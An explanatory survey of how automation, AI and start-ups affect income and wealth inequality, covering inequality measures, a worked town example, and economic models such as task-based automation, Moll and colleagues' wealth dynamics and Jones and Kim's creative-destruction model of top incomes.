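# Automation, new firms and income inequality in start-up economies

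## What a start-up economy is and how income gaps are measured

Economists and sociologists study how automation and new technology firms affect income inequality. Automation here means using machines or software, including artificial intelligence (AI), for tasks that people did before, such as welding a car door or answering a customer's complaint. A start-up is a young firm built to grow fast, often with money raised by selling shares. Start-ups write and sell much of the software that automates work, and a successful one can make its owners rich within a few years while employing fairly few people. Economists disagree about how this affects everyone else.

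Statistics offices cannot observe whether a firm intends to grow fast, so they use stand-ins such as age and growth. One indicator from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, is *Start-ups (up to 2 years old) in information industries*, which covers every employer in those industries that is no more than two years old. The OECD's *Reader's guide* uses growth instead, defining a "scaler" as a firm of 10 to 249 employees that has averaged 10% growth in staff or turnover over three years. A new web consultancy with one employee and no plans to grow can pass the age test, and a twenty-year-old maker of window frames can be a scaler. Researchers who want firms closer to the everyday meaning of "start-up" tend to look at financing. *The OECD Start-ups Database*, which follows nearly 4.5 million firms born between 2000 and 2025, includes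 their financing rounds, founding teams and eventual sales. Studies of start-ups sometimes reach different answers because they counted different firms.

Fast-growing start-ups get their funding mostly from venture capital, which is money that investors provide in return for shares. Venture capital investment came to 1.2% of GDP in OECD countries in 2021, according to the OECD's *Start-up driven innovation and growth*. Equity means ownership shares, including the shares and options that a firm gives its staff. If a founder sells a fifth of her firm to investors for $2 million, she owns the rest of a firm worth $10 million on paper. But if the $2 million goes into the firm's bank account, she has no more cash to spend than before. Much of the trouble in measuring start-up incomes comes from this gap between paper wealth and cash.

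A start-up economy is a city, region or country where start-ups, and the firms that have grown from them, produce an unusually large share of income or exports. There are few such places. In the second quarter of 2026, the San Francisco Bay Area had about a fifth of all US venture deals and more than two-thirds of the money, $98.6 billion of some $144 billion, according to the data firm PitchBook (2026). The AI developer Anthropic raised $65 billion of the Bay Area's total. Without that round, the area's share of the money drops to about 43%, still double its share of the deals. Quarterly totals also vary widely. Bishop (2026) reports in *Rocket fuel* that US funding fell by 40% in the third quarter, while the Seattle area had its best quarter in at least a decade. Annual figures are steadier, and they show that funding is concentrated among firms as well as places. In 2025, Californian firms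 took about 60% of US venture capital, and the 3.2% of deals worth $100 million or more took 67% of it, according to the industry's trade association, NVCA (2026).

Israel is the usual example of a national start-up economy. Its high-tech firms, which include more than start-ups, provided 10% of jobs, 20% of GDP and 52% of exports in 2023, according to *The Contribution of Israel's High-Tech Sector to Economic Resilience and Macroeconomic Performance*, which puts the GDP share at twice that of the United States. Output per worker in the sector was therefore about two and a quarter times that in the rest of the economy. These figures do not show how much of the difference goes to workers as pay and how much goes to shareholders in Israel or abroad.

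### Income, wealth and the usual measures

Income is what a person receives over a period, normally a year, while wealth is what the person owns at a given moment, less debts. Income comes either from work, as wages and benefits, or from owning assets, as profits, dividends, interest, rent and gains on sale, which are together called capital income. Income inequality is how unevenly a year's income is spread across people or households, and wealth inequality is how unevenly wealth is spread. The two often diverge. For example, a founder with a large shareholding and a modest salary is wealthy but has an ordinary income.

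Researchers also have to choose whether to measure income before or after taxes and benefits. The choice matters because a city's before-tax inequality can rise while its after-tax inequality barely changes. Before-tax income is wages plus capital income, though some series add pensions. After-tax income subtracts taxes and adds benefits, and the more careful series also try to include the value of public services.

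The **Gini coefficient** compresses a whole distribution into one number between 0, where everyone has the same, and 1, where one person has everything. Draw two people at random, note the difference between their incomes, and repeat for every possible pair. The Gini is the average difference divided by twice the average income:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ)

where n is the number of people, μ their average income and xᵢ the income of person i. The **top income share** is cruder and easier to read: the part of all income that goes to a top group, such as the highest-paid 1%.

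The **labour share** is the part of total income or output that workers receive as wages and benefits. In the United States it is lower now than in the late twentieth century. Automation affects it directly. If a firm makes $1 million of output and pays $600,000 in wages, its labour share is 60%. If software then takes over half the work and the firm halves its wage bill while output stays the same, the share falls to 30%, and the other 70% goes to whoever owns the firm and the software. Because the labour share divides income by source rather than by person, a fall in it does not necessarily widen the gaps between people. Workers might own stock in the firm, though most own little.

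All of these measures are in money terms, but people at different incomes buy different things. *Inequality and Creative Destruction* (Blundell, Jaravel and Toivanen, 2022), a survey of research on innovation and inequality, cites evidence that in the United States the goods richer households buy have been getting cheaper relative to the goods poorer households buy. Where that happens, a Gini calculated from money incomes understates how much the gap in living standards has grown.

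### A town of 100 people

Suppose fifty people in a town earn $30,000 a year, forty earn $60,000 and ten earn $110,000, all in wages. The town's total income is $5 million. The top 1% is one person, who receives 2.2% of the total. The average income is $50,000, and the average difference between two residents' incomes is $24,000. The Gini coefficient is that difference divided by twice the average income, or 0.24.

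One of the ten best-paid residents has also built a small software firm, which cost her almost nothing to set up and which she owns outright. A buyer from another city pays her $1 million for it. Her income that year is $1.11 million, the town's is $6 million, and the top 1% share rises from 2.2% to 18.5%. The Gini rises by about half, to 0.365, which is a large change but much smaller than the eightfold rise in the top share. The Gini changes less because it averages income differences over every pair of residents, and the founder is in only about 2% of the pairs. The bottom fifty still earn $30,000 each, but their share of the town's income falls from 30% to 25%.

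Now suppose that she turns the offer down. She owns a firm worth $1 million, but her tax return shows only her wages, so no income measure changes. Wealth statistics would include the change if the firm's value were known. Some economists therefore treat the yearly rise in the value of unsold assets as income. Say the firm gained $200,000 in value in each of five years and she sold it at the end of the fifth. Counting the gain each year puts the top share at 6% in all five years, while counting it all at the sale puts the share at 2.2% for four years and 18.5% in the fifth. Both methods are defensible, but a city with many unlisted firms will look much more equal under the second until its founders sell.

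If the town taxes the gain at 25% and divides the proceeds equally, each resident, including those in the bottom half, receives $2,500. If all hundred residents had owned equal shares of the firm from the start, the sale would have made the town more equal than before.

| Case | Top 1% share | Gini | Average income, bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sale | 2.2% | 0.24 | $30,000 |
| Founder sells for $1 million | 18.5% | 0.365 | $30,000 |
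| Founder keeps her shares; paper gain left out | 2.2% | 0.24 | $30,000 |
| Founder sells; 25% tax on the gain, shared equally | 14.4% | 0.32 | $32,500 |
| Residents own the firm equally and sell | 2.0% | 0.20 | $40,000 |

Every row with a sale has the same firm, buyer and price. The table omits the labour share because national accounts do not count gains on sale as income, so the sale itself would not change that share.

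### Four channels and two opposed claims

In the town, a new firm can affect incomes only through the founder's gain. In their review chapter, *Entrepreneurship, Innovation, and Income Inequality*, El Fatihi and Wilmers describe four ways new firms can affect incomes.

Start-ups affect income gaps most directly through founders' own incomes. Many of the highest earners in the US are business owners, and Blundell and colleagues cite research on tax records showing that business income exceeds wages at the very top. Venture capital has increased what successful founders can earn. Irie (2024), in *Innovations in Entrepreneurial Finance and Top Wealth Inequality*, cites an estimate that venture-backed firms' share of US stock-market value rose from under 5% in the 1970s to 41%. Outside funding lets a founder build a much larger firm, but it leaves her with a smaller share of the firm and less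 of the risk.

Innovation can also affect income inequality through pay within firms. A firm earns more when it wins a valuable patent. In the US study that Blundell and colleagues describe, the resulting pay gains went mostly to men and to workers in the top half of the pay scale, who would have been expensive to replace. They also report British evidence that innovative firms give less-educated workers better wage growth when those workers have social skills the firm needs, so innovation does not always widen pay gaps.

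New firms also influence which tasks machines take over and which new tasks appear for people. A start-up can sell software that replaces a clerk, or software that lets the clerk do work that used to need an accountant. When automation takes over the tasks of less-skilled workers, demand shifts towards skilled workers and the pay gap widens. New tasks can offset this, depending on who can do them. These effects spread to every firm that buys the software, so they can be large even where start-ups employ very few people.

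The last channel is ideas that justify inequality. If voters believe that founders earned their fortunes unaided, they may accept low taxes on those fortunes, or wide pay gaps in firms outside technology. *Entrepreneurialism*, a review of the literature, treats this outlook as an ideology that legitimises institutions and frames political choices. *Neoliberal Ideology and the Myth of the Self-Made Entrepreneur* (2022) traces it through the politics of Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan, who praised entrepreneurs as heroes but mostly enacted policies that did little for real entrepreneurs. This channel is much the hardest to test, because tax records don't show what people think is fair.

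El Fatihi and Wilmers find the evidence strong that new firms and innovation add to inequality, but they are less sure that inequality rises because an economy has become more innovative. Both can be true because innovation can contribute to the level of inequality without causing it to rise. If one resident of the town had sold a firm every year for decades, founders would account for a large part of the town's inequality but not for any increase in it.

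One claim in the research is that new firms concentrate income among a few owners and skilled staff. Software costs little to copy, so a firm can serve millions of customers with a few hundred employees, and the profits go to shareholders. The opposing claim is that new firms unseat incumbents, create jobs and help people who started with little to move up. This view rests on creative destruction, the replacement of established firms and products by new ones, so a founder's high income should last only until rivals copy or overtake her product. Blundell and colleagues take this argument seriously but caution that the winners can use their money to keep rivals out, lobby over taxes and patents, and give their children a head start.

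Figures for a single year are not enough to decide between the claims. If a different resident of the town sold a firm each year for a century, the top share would lie between 17% and 18.5% every year, depending on the seller's wage, and everyone who lived through the whole century would have one turn at the top. If the same family made the sale every time, the annual Gini and top share would be almost the same as in the first case. Telling the two cases apart requires data on income mobility, the chance that a person moves up or down the ranking over time, which means following the same people for years. Marinoni (2022), in *Who Gains from Creative Destruction?*, compares measures of high-growth start-ups in US localities with both local inequality and local mobility.

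Jobs raise a similar counting problem. The net gain from a start-up's hundred new jobs is what remains after subtracting the jobs lost at the older firm it displaces, which may be in another place. Income inequality can also encourage start-ups, because people with high incomes save more and new firms need savings. Finding many start-ups and wide income gaps in the same city therefore doesn't show which caused the other. Antonelli, Pialli and Tubiana (2026) study US metropolitan areas from 2006 to 2018 to see whether growing top-income inequality affects the formation of new businesses.

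## Models of automation: wages, profits and the owners of capital

In the town of 100 people, the founder's money came from a buyer in another city, so nobody's wage changed. The effects of automation are harder to trace because it changes what firms pay for labour and for machines at the same time. Economists separate these effects using models, which are sets of assumptions written as equations. Solving the equations shows what the assumptions imply, but not whether they hold in any real place. When two models give different results, it helps to find the assumption on which they differ and then look for evidence about it.

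### Tasks, wages and new kinds of work

Most recent work starts from the task model in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), which describes production as a list of tasks. Making and selling a car, for example, involves welding, painting, bookkeeping and answering customers. The firm gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Automation increases the number of tasks that machines can do.

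When a machine takes over a task, the labour share falls, an effect that Acemoglu and Restrepo call displacement. But the product also gets cheaper, so the firm sells more and needs more people for the tasks that machines still cannot do. This productivity effect raises wages. Firms also invent tasks in which people have the advantage, such as managing websites in the 1990s, and this reinstatement effect raises the labour share.

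Suppose an economy has 100 tasks and customers always divide their spending equally among them. Workers do 70 of the tasks and receive 70% of output as wages, and the owners of machines receive the other 30%. Machines then take over ten of the workers' tasks, so workers receive 60%. Total wages rise only if 60% of the new output is more than 70% of the old, so output has to grow by more than 70/60 − 1, or about 16.7%.

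Suppose firms automate ten tasks, in each of which a person costs 30% more than a machine. The direct saving is worth less than 3% of output. But if firms can rent any number of extra machines at today's price, they will rent many more, and output will grow by about 22%. Total wages will then rise by about 4.5%, assuming the number of workers stays the same.

| Case | Output | Total wages | Income of machine owners |
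|---|---|---|---|
| Workers do 70 tasks | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Ten tasks automated, output unchanged | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Ten tasks automated, output up 16.7% | 116.7 | 70 | 46.7 |
| Ten tasks automated, extra machines at today's rent | 121.9 | 73.1 | 48.8 |

The owners' income in the table includes what they spend on replacing worn-out machines. Even in the last row, the owners gain far more than the workers. The workers' gain disappears if the extra demand pushes up the rent on machines by only about 7%.

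New tasks for people can restore the labour share, and they do so faster when they replace automated tasks than when they add to the total. If ten new tasks replace ten that machines were doing, workers go from 60 back to 70 tasks out of 100. If the ten are added to the existing 100 instead, the labour share rises only to 63.6%, and it takes about 33 new tasks to get back to 70%.

Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to estimate the effects of these forces in the United States. They attribute the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. The estimate relies on the model because nobody observes tasks moving between people and machines across a whole economy. Researchers infer the movement largely from changes in each industry's labour share, which can also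 change for other reasons, such as firms gaining the power to charge higher prices.

### New products and phases of inequality

The example does not explain why firms automate when they do. David Hémous and Morten Olsen treat automation as a business decision in *The Rise of the Machines* (2022). In their model, innovators create new products that low-skilled and high-skilled workers make together. A firm can later pay for research that lets machines replace its low-skilled workers, but the research is worth the cost only if those workers' wages are high enough.

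The economy in this model goes through three phases. At first low-skilled wages are low, so few firms automate, and the pay gap between low-skilled and high-skilled workers stays fairly stable. New products keep adding to the demand for low-skilled workers, which raises their wages until automation becomes profitable. In the second phase automation spreads quickly, the pay gap widens, the labour share falls, and low-skilled wages may stagnate or drop for a while. In the third phase new products arrive about as fast as firms automate old ones, so the automated share of the economy stops growing. Low-skilled wages rise again, though more slowly than high-skilled wages.

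The same process of innovation therefore both helps and hurts low-skilled workers. A start-up that launches a product needs people to make it, but the wages it helps to push up give other firms a reason to automate. The model predicts that low-skilled wages will not stagnate permanently and that the pay gap will not return to its original size. It also implies that a study covering only the second phase would make automation look worse for low-skilled workers than a study of the whole history would. Hémous and Olsen focus mainly on pay, however, so they say little about large fortunes.

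### Why fortunes can grow faster

Whether workers gained in the 100-task economy depended on the rent for machines. Textbook growth models usually hold the long-run return on saving fixed, so savers will fund any number of machines without requiring a higher return. The lasting gains from automation then go to workers, although some groups can still lose. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) changes the assumption of a fixed return.

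In their model every household faces a small risk each year of losing its whole fortune. The owner might die without passing it on, a business might fail, or an heir might spend everything. The household then starts again with only its wages. Because fortunes keep vanishing, other households have to keep building new ones, and they do this fast enough only if saving pays well. The return on wealth, r, settles at

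r = ρ + pσα

where ρ is the rate at which households discount the future, p is the yearly chance of losing a fortune, σ measures how reluctant people are to move spending from one year to another, and α is the share of income that goes to capital after replacing worn-out machines. Moll and colleagues set p at 4.5% and σ at 2 for the United States. With those values, a ten-point rise in capital's share adds 0.9 of a percentage point to the return on wealth every year.

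That may look small, but it compounds for households that go a long time without a loss. Their wealth grows at a rate of pα a year, while fortunes vanish at a rate of p. The ratio between the two is α, and it sets how far the largest fortunes pull away from the rest. Where wages are equal, the share of income going to the top fraction q of households is

S(q) = q^(1 − α)

If α rises from 20% to 30%, the top 1% share goes from 2.5% to 4%, and the top 0.1% share doubles from 0.4% to 0.8%. The proportional increase is larger for groups nearer the top.

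Moll and colleagues find that a higher capital share widens income gaps only a little if ownership stays the same, even though the rich own most of the capital. In 1980 the top 1% of Americans received 15.3% of capital income and 8.3% of labour income, so moving ten points of national income from labour to capital would add only 0.7 of a point to their share of all income. Their share rose by about ten points between 1980 and 2012. In the model, most of the effect on inequality comes from ownership becoming more concentrated.

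The simple version of the model predicts top income shares that are much too low, since the top 1% already received 10% of US income in 1980. A fuller version therefore lets only 6.6% of households invest in businesses, where returns are higher and riskier. Everyone else holds safe bonds, and the investors can borrow from them. Separating the two kinds of assets also helps reconcile the model's prediction of higher returns with the decades-long fall in safe interest rates, because the return on business capital rose over the same period. Moll and colleagues estimate that the richest Americans borrow about 30 cents for every dollar of their own, so cheap borrowing raises the return on their wealth.

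To test how much automation could explain, Moll and colleagues assumed that it caused the entire fall in the US labour share between 1980 and 2014, when capital's share rose from 34.5% to 42.8%. They assigned more of the automation to wage groups that did more routine work. In their model, real wages fall by 10% for workers at the 25th percentile and rise by 7% at the 95th. Total income falls by 5% to 10% in the bottom half and stays roughly flat up to the 80th percentile. It rises by about 20% for households just inside the top 1% and by 55% for the top 0.1%. With the same automation, the standard model with a fixed return on saving produces gains of 10% to 18% for everyone.

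The simulation reproduces 70% to 75% of the actual increase in inequality at the very top, but it assumes that automation caused the whole fall in the labour share, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. *Uneven Growth* shows that higher price markups or lower taxes on capital would have the same effect on top fortunes if they moved capital's after-tax share by the same amount, so top incomes alone are not enough to tell which of the three was at work. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which uses the same mechanism for growing fortunes, cites research by the economist Matthew Rognlie that attributes much of the measured rise in capital's share to housing and markups. Housing matters less here, because Moll and colleagues use figures for non-financial companies, but the point about markups still applies.

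Top incomes in the model also take much longer to rise than they did in the United States, a weakness Moll and colleagues acknowledge. A likely reason is that every investor in the model draws from the same range of returns, whereas a successful founder may earn exceptional returns for years. New firms can also reduce older fortunes by taking customers from established firms, but *Uneven Growth* leaves out this competition.

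### When workers cannot insure themselves

In *Uneven Growth* a household's wages are steady, but in Bayraktar's (2026) *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, workers can move between a low-skilled and a high-skilled state. Automation can change the probability of moving. Markets are incomplete because workers cannot buy insurance against a loss of skill. They can only save, so those with little wealth have to cut their spending when their pay falls.

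Automation in this model creates extra profits because firms get more work done than they pay people to do. Bayraktar assumes that 45% of these profits reach domestic households and the rest goes elsewhere, for example to foreign owners. Households receive the 45% in proportion to their wealth. A low-skilled household with large savings can therefore make up some of its lost wages, but one with no savings gets none of the profits.

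Bayraktar compares pessimistic and optimistic assumptions about automation. In the pessimistic case, automation makes skills harder to gain and easier to lose, and it makes existing equipment obsolete so quickly that the share of capital needing replacement each year rises from 6% to about 19%. Output is 22% lower than without automation, and consumption falls by about half. In the optimistic case, productivity rises faster and equipment lasts longer, so output is 44% higher and consumption 18% higher. Even then, the consumption of low-skilled households with little wealth falls by about 17%.

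Raising the share of profits that reaches domestic households from zero to 60% increases total consumption by only 1.5% in the pessimistic case. This changes how much profit stays in the country but not how it is divided between households, so it doesn't show what would happen if every household had an equal stake. The assumption about skills has a much larger effect. If automation helps people move up in skill instead of pushing them down, consumption in the pessimistic case nearly doubles at the same level of automation. Bayraktar had no direct estimate of this effect, so the two cases are more useful for identifying what to measure than as forecasts.

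### AI and highly paid work

Earlier automation mostly took over routine work in low- and middle-paid jobs. AI can also do some of the work of analysts, programmers and lawyers, which could narrow wage gaps. Emma Rockall, Marina Tavares and Carlo Pizzinelli examine this possibility in *AI Adoption and Inequality* (2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper that combines household data with a task model.

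In one model, wage inequality can fall as AI displaces highly paid workers, while wealth inequality rises. Highly paid workers own more assets, so they gain more from higher returns on capital. AI also tends to complement their work, which can raise their productivity and limit the fall in wage inequality. Wealth inequality rises more when firms choose how much AI to adopt, because replacing expensive labour saves the most money, which leads them to adopt more.

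Suppose an analyst earns $150,000 and owns $1 million in shares that pay 5% a year, while a clerk earns $40,000 and owns no shares. AI cuts the analyst's pay by 10% and raises the return on shares to 6%. Their wage gap shrinks by $15,000, but the gap between their total incomes shrinks by only $5,000, and the clerk is no better off. An analyst with $2 million in shares would lose $15,000 in wages and gain $20,000 in dividends, so the gap in total income would widen. Wage data alone would show inequality falling in both cases.

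Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, reach a different result for wages because they group workers by their relationship to AI rather than by their earnings. Pay falls for workers whom AI can replace, such as customer service staff and routine coders, even as the economy grows. Pay for nurses and managers, who neither build AI nor compete with it, grows as fast as GDP. Pay for the engineers and researchers who build AI grows faster than GDP because every other industry must compete for them. The pay gap between AI builders and replaceable workers depends only on how productive AI is, so training more builders would not close it.

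The basic version of this model has no owners of capital, since workers produce the AI and competition leaves no profit. Profits appear when a single company controls AI. It charges more, so firms use less AI and the wage gap is smaller than under competition. But total output is also lower, and the company's owner collects the profit, which a wage survey would again miss. In the Bay Area, many people who build AI are paid partly in equity, so they can gain both as workers and as owners.

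### If capital can replace labour

In all of these models, people still have work that machines cannot do, or cannot do as cheaply. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel ask what happens when that stops being true. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

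Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. They argue that when the rich accumulate more capital, each machine earns less and each worker earns more, so the process corrects itself. A hammer, for example, is worth less when there aren't enough hands to use it. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not replaced labour easily in the United States. In their view, advanced AI and robots would remove this correction, because robots don't need workers to operate them. Owners could keep adding robots without pushing the return down much, and nearly all income would eventually go to capital.

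A person's income would then depend on how much they owned. The US Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel say that if everyone's wealth earned the same return, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75. They expect it to go higher, because shares would gain more from automation than houses and far fewer people own shares.

After that, differences in saving would drive inequality. If two families with equal fortunes earn 10% a year, and one reinvests nine-tenths of its income while the other reinvests half, the first will be about six and a half times as rich after 50 years. No one could catch up through wages any more. In Trammell and Patel's account, start-ups add to inequality because the fastest-growing firms are often private, and only founders, early staff and large investors can own them. New founders now displace some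 old fortunes, but Trammell and Patel expect this to end if AI systems take over founding firms, because the systems' owners would collect the gains. They conclude that little apart from a steep, worldwide tax on capital could keep inequality in check.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income could rise a good deal but doubts that it would approach 100%. Albrecht argues that this would happen only if people had no advantage in any task, or if capital kept growing faster than labour without limit. The second condition requires the return on new machines to stay permanently above the return savers demand, however many machines there are. A shortage of land or energy could push it below that level. So could technical progress, because a better robot next year makes this year's robot less valuable. Someone who buys a $100,000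 machine and wants a 5% return needs it to earn $15,000 a year if it loses 10% of its value annually, but $35,000 if it loses 30%.

This is a strong objection to the claim that labour's share must go to zero, but a weaker one to the worry about inequality, because a capital share that stopped at 70% would still be roughly double today's. Albrecht also leaves aside who owns the capital and uses the split between capital and labour as a proxy for inequality, which he admits is a big assumption.

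Owners of machines may earn little even when machines are abundant. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) relays two thought experiments from the economist Garett Jones in which capital's share of income falls to zero. In one, machines always need people, so adding a great many makes each one nearly worthless. In the other, machines replace people perfectly and become so plentiful that, like air, they have no price. These deliberately extreme cases show that capital's share depends on how fast prices fall as quantities rise. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by contrast, capital's share approaches 100% even when tasks cannot easily substitute for one another, because automation spreads to new tasks fast enough to offset the growing share of spending on the tasks left to people.

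Another reply concerns things that people want from other people. People may not want to watch robots play football or have a robot as a priest. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell himself grants that such "human-intrinsic" goods make the original argument too hasty. If people spent 40% of all income on things that only humans can provide, using no machines, workers would receive at least 40% of income no matter how many robots there were. The outcome depends on whether that fraction rises or falls as people get richer. It would probably fall if most income went to a few owners who saved nearly all of it, because savings pay for machines rather than concerts. Wages for this work might also be very uneven, as they already are among musicians and footballers.

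These replies deal with how much income goes to capital, but inequality also depends on who owns the capital. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, treat inequality as the result of each income source's share of the total, how unevenly people own that source, and whether the same people own several. Labour is spread fairly evenly because everyone has one brain, while capital can accumulate and be inherited. They also allow for foreign owners, whose profits leave the country and so do not appear in its domestic income gaps. A region whose start-ups belong mostly to outside investors could therefore look fairly equal while its residents received little of what the firms earned.

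Ownership could also change in ways the equations don't cover. The blogger thezvi notes in *Dos Capital* that Trammell and Patel implicitly assume that everyone will respect property claims forever and at any scale, and that a working government will still be able to tax them. Governments could also spread ownership in advance, as in the version of the town where every resident owned an equal share of the firm.

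## Models of new firms and top incomes

Moll and colleagues leave out competition from new firms, which is central to Jones and Kim's explanation in *A Schumpeterian Model of Top Income Inequality* (2014). Jones and Kim asked why the top 1%'s share of income had risen sharply in the United States since the early 1980s but only from 7.4% to 9.0% in France. "Schumpeterian" refers to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who popularised the idea of creative destruction.

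### A founder's income until a rival arrives

In the simplest version of Jones and Kim's model, a founder starts with an income of y₀, which grows at a rate m each year while her firm lasts. Each year, a rival with a better product replaces her with probability d. She then goes back to an ordinary job, and the rival starts at y₀. Their "entrepreneurs" include novelists, surgeons with a new technique and managers who earn a promotion through a breakthrough.

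It takes ln(y/y₀)/m years for a founder's income to reach some level y. Combining that with the chance of lasting so long gives

Share of founders with income above y = (y/y₀)^(−d/m)

This is a Pareto distribution, a pattern that economists have long found among top incomes. Each time the income level doubles, the number of people above it falls by the same proportion. Jones and Kim measure inequality within the distribution as

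η = m/d

and the top 1% receives a share of 100^(η − 1).

Suppose founders' incomes grow at a rate m of 3% a year and founders exit at a rate d of 6% a year. A founder's income takes 23 years to double, and a quarter of founders last that long. Inequality, m/d, is 0.5. If everyone's income followed this pattern, the top 1% would get 10% of all income. If d falls to 5%, the average founder lasts 20 years instead of 17, inequality rises to 0.6, and the top 1% would get 16%. The three extra years have a large effect because they come when a founder's income is highest.

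The share formula is the same as in *Uneven Growth*, except that m/d replaces capital's share of income. Fortunes vanish at a fixed rate in that model, but here the rate depends on how easily rivals can enter.

At every level of the top, the richest tenth gets the same fraction of the group's income. The top 0.1% gets the same fraction of the top 1%'s income as the top 1% gets of the top 10%'s. For US wages, that fraction was about a quarter before 1980 and close to 40% by 2010. Jones and Kim point out that a general rise in the pay of skilled people could not have caused this increase. If every surgeon and programmer earned 20% more, the best-paid would still earn the same multiple of what the others earn. Models in which automation widens the gap between skilled and low-skilled workers therefore do not explain this part of the rise in inequality.

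### How one boom can push both ways

Information technology can raise m. A founder with a website can sell to the whole world almost at once, so her income grows faster for the same effort. But her rivals can reach her customers just as easily, so d can rise too. Jones and Kim see the same two effects in globalisation, which gives a founder foreign customers and foreign competitors. The top share rises if m increases by a larger proportion than d.

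| Case | m | d | Inequality (m/d) | Top 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3% | 6% | 0.50 | 10% |
| Rivals arrive less often | 3% | 5% | 0.60 | 16% |
| Founders' incomes grow faster | 4% | 6% | 0.67 | 22% |
| Both rates rise by a third | 4% | 8% | 0.50 | 10% |
| Entry rises more than growth | 4% | 10% | 0.40 | 6% |

In the fourth case, founders rise and fall faster than before, but the boom leaves yearly top income shares unchanged.

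In Jones and Kim's fuller version, founders choose how hard to work, and other people choose between an ordinary job and looking for new ideas. Someone who finds a better idea takes over a founder's market, although established founders block some new ideas, 20% of them in the baseline case. The effect of a rise in inequality on workers now depends on its cause. With the baseline values, a rise in inequality from 0.5 to 0.6 makes wages about 12% higher, because founders have improved their products further. Workers keep that gain if the rise came from faster growth in founders' incomes and the search for new ideas carried on as before. If it came from a fall in d from 6% to 5%, new ideas also arrive less often, and economic growth slows from 2.0% to 1.7% a year. After about 33 years, workers are worse off than if d had stayed at 6%.

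Jones and Kim assume that people dislike risk, so even a rise in m can slow growth in their model. When the rewards for success become more uneven, fewer people give up a steady wage to look for new ideas, so fewer rivals appear and inequality rises further. The economist Joshua Gans, in Digitopoly's *Creative Destruction and Inequality*, illustrates this with Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up programme Y Combinator. In the model, someone who helps founders grow faster raises average income and inequality but lowers long-run growth. Gans doubts that would-be founders are so cautious, and Jones and Kim accept that the effect would disappear if firms indifferent to risk did the research.

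### Does entry lower top incomes or raise them?

Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2016), in *Innovation and Top Income Inequality*, start from a similar idea of creative destruction but reach a different conclusion about new firms. In their model, an innovator gets a lead over firms that use the previous technology. If the lead lets her charge one and a half times her costs, a third of the price is profit. Once competitors have copied part of the technology, she might charge only 1.2 times her costs, and profit falls to a sixth of the price. With more innovation, more markets have a firm with a new lead, so the owners' share of income rises whether the innovator is a newcomer or an established firm.

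New firms bring in new owners. Where new firms innovate more, workers' children have a better chance of becoming owners, so income mobility rises along with the share of income going to top earners. Established firms that lobby against new firms weaken both effects.

In Jones and Kim's simple model, a new founder starts at the bottom of the range of founders' incomes, whereas in Aghion and colleagues' model she earns a full profit margin from the start. Jones and Kim's fuller model is closer to Aghion and colleagues' because a successful rival takes over at the old founder's level. Competition then reduces inequality only because founders who expect to lose their market sooner put less work into building it. Aghion and colleagues note that a rise in entry that founders did not expect would leave inequality unchanged in Jones and Kim's fuller model.

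### Checking the model against tax returns

Incomes in Jones and Kim's simple model grow too slowly to explain real fortunes, since an income growing at 3% a year takes 77 years to grow tenfold. Their fuller model therefore lets the incomes of a small group grow very fast for a short time, and each member has a slightly more than 50% chance of leaving the group within a year. Jones and Kim compared the fuller model with US tax returns from 1979 to 1990 and with published figures for 1995–96.

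To estimate how fast this group's pay grows, Jones and Kim looked at the people in the top 10% by wages whose pay was rising fastest. Their pay grew about 24% a year in 1979–81, 30% in 1988–90 and 44% in 1995–96. With these growth rates, the model puts η at 0.40 for the second period and 0.56 for the third, compared with actual values of 0.48 and 0.55. It matches the first period exactly only because Jones and Kim chose one of the model's rates to make it match.

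Jones and Kim call their exercise suggestive, and it is weaker still as evidence about start-ups because the tax data cover wages and salaries. A founder who got rich by selling her shares would not show up as rich. Jones and Kim also counted any fall in pay of more than 40% as a replacement, which happened to about 6% of top earners a year, but some of those people may have retired or lost a bonus. The data support the idea that the fastest-growing top incomes began to grow faster, but they are much weaker evidence about whether rivals displaced top earners.

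### Are founders' gains temporary?

Mark Packard and Per Bylund argue in *On the relationship between inequality and entrepreneurship* (2018) that inequality between individuals comes mainly from the abnormal gains of creative destruction. In *Defining inequality and how entrepreneurship affects the market*, Bylund told West (2017) that an innovation increases inequality and competition then reduces it, as with Apple's iPod and iPhone. Packard and Bylund also doubt that income is the right thing to measure, because well-being does not rise in proportion to it.

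Their account fits Jones and Kim's model if d is high. But founders' gains can all be temporary while inequality is permanent, as in the town where a different resident sold a firm every year. Competition also reduces profits only for whoever owns the firm at the time. If the software founder in the town of 100 people sells her firm for $1 million and a rival ruins it two years later, the buyer bears the loss. Apple's iPod lost its market largely to Apple's own iPhone, so the gains stayed with the same shareholders.

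There is good evidence that rivals' innovations hurt established firms. In *Measuring Creative Destruction* (2024), Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues used language models to compare the technologies that US listed firms described in their annual reports with other firms' recent patents. Firms whose exposure to rivals' innovations was one standard deviation higher (a typical-sized difference) had profit growth about 11% lower over one year and 29% lower over five. Industries with more of this displacement did not become more productive on average, but the gaps between their firms widened. The measure leaves out unlisted firms and unpatented ideas, so it misses many start-ups.

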